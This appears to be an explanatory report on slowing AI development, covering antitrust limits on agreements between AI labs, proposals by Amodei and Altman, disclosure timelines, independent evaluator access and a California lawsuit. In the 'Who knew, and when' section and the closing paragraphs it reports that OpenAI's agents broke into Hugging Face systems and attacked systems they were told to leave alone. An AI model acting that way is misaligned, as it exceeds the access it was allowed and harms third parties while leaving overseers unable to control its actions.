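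Strict-sounding rules could also demand very little. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate one that it treats as its real policy. He worries that a company's risk report could meet the legal requirements without revealing much. This is a reason for regulators to check the work themselves, whether a company supports regulation or opposes it.

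### When agreeing to slow down is illegal

If several developers want to slow down, but not alone, they could try to agree on a common pace. American competition law makes this risky. It forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is a standard example. A safety motive doesn't necessarily excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding by its members, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

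One company can legally delay its own model, as Anthropic did, and several companies can jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all. But if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised one another not to train a model beyond a certain perplexity score for two years, customers could plausibly sue because they would get weaker models than competition might have produced.

A lawsuit filed on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, alleged an illegal agreement to slow down. Amodei had said in the essay that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also urged companies to set standards together while legislation was still on its way. Altman publicly agreed with him within a day. A lawyer for the plaintiffs might call that exchange an offer and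 an acceptance, even if a safety researcher might welcome it. However, the specific promise Altman matched was to admit independent evaluators, which doesn't limit how much either company produces.

Officials replied that cooperation on safety needs no exemption from competition law. Altman had similarly written on 14 September that OpenAI didn't need an exemption or a new law to start giving the public more assurance, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He and the officials are probably right about sharing incident reports or methods for testing models. But an agreed limit on capability is much closer to an agreement to restrict output, and a private plaintiff could sue over such a limit even if the government had issued a supportive statement.

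The Washington Monthly attacked the idea of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. A broad exemption would be dangerous because executives allowed to meet about the pace of development could also discuss prices or how to keep out new competitors. A narrow exemption could reduce that danger by covering only safety limits, requiring an official to be present, and expiring on a set date. It would still let a few companies decide among themselves how fast AI should advance.

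A law would avoid most of this problem, because companies that obey a limit set by Congress don't need a private agreement. Amodei's proposal does better on this point than Altman and Brockman's, which depends on the kind of agreement most likely to end up in court. A law would also let the public argue about where to set the limit before it took effect.

Competition law explains why developers haven't agreed on a common speed, but it doesn't prevent a company from publishing its incident figures, letting evaluators in or delaying its own training. After Altman's September statement, OpenAI in particular can't easily use the law as an excuse.

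### Who knew, and when

The public first heard about the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. The agents had broken in between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, so it couldn't have warned anyone before then. METR published its detailed account on 26 August, more than five weeks later.

Anthropic first reported its delay in its October prospectus, among 93 pages of risks, five weeks before Amodei made it headline news. The delay wasn't hidden, since anyone could read the prospectus, but investors' lawyers were much more likely to read it than ordinary citizens were.

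Employees know about dangers even earlier. Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had fears about unreleased models, which legislators can't examine. Anthropic has also postponed full internal use of one frontier model.

In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying he feared that self-improving AI would eventually destroy humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger wrote that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was more than 10 percent, according to Reporter.gr's *Η σύγκρουση μεταξύ χρημάτων και ασφάλειας προκαλεί μια τεράστια κρίση*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. Such public warnings show voters how worried some insiders are, but voters need test results to judge whether the worry is justified.

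Embedded evaluators can supply some of that evidence. Six METR researchers have had access to new Claude models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. However, thezvi says the labs haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Secrecy aimed at rivals can therefore also limit what safety evaluators see.

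Outsiders especially need independent evidence about why AI progress is speeding up. Amodei says the main cause is AI's growing ability to build more AI. Pachocki says the acceleration at OpenAI in 2026 came mainly from long-term investment in research and computing power, and less from automation. Both may be right about their own companies. The cause affects which law would work, because Amodei's waiting period would slow only the progress that depends on AI doing the research. If most progress comes from more computing power and earlier research, Congress would also need his capability thresholds.

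OpenAI published perplexity figures from its pretraining. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that laboratories usually guard such figures closely, and that Pachocki admitted publishing them would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress. A company that wanted only to protect its position would have kept them private. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that such openness can make restraint easier when rivals fear each other's hidden progress. The figures are less useful to voters, who would learn more from knowing how often OpenAI's agents attack systems they were told to leave alone.

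Disclosure can still lead to public action. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing models without necessary safeguards. The suit cited the Hugging Face attack, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, but a public official could act on information that had come out four months earlier. The suit also gives other developers a reason to publish less about their next accident, unless a law requires them to report it.
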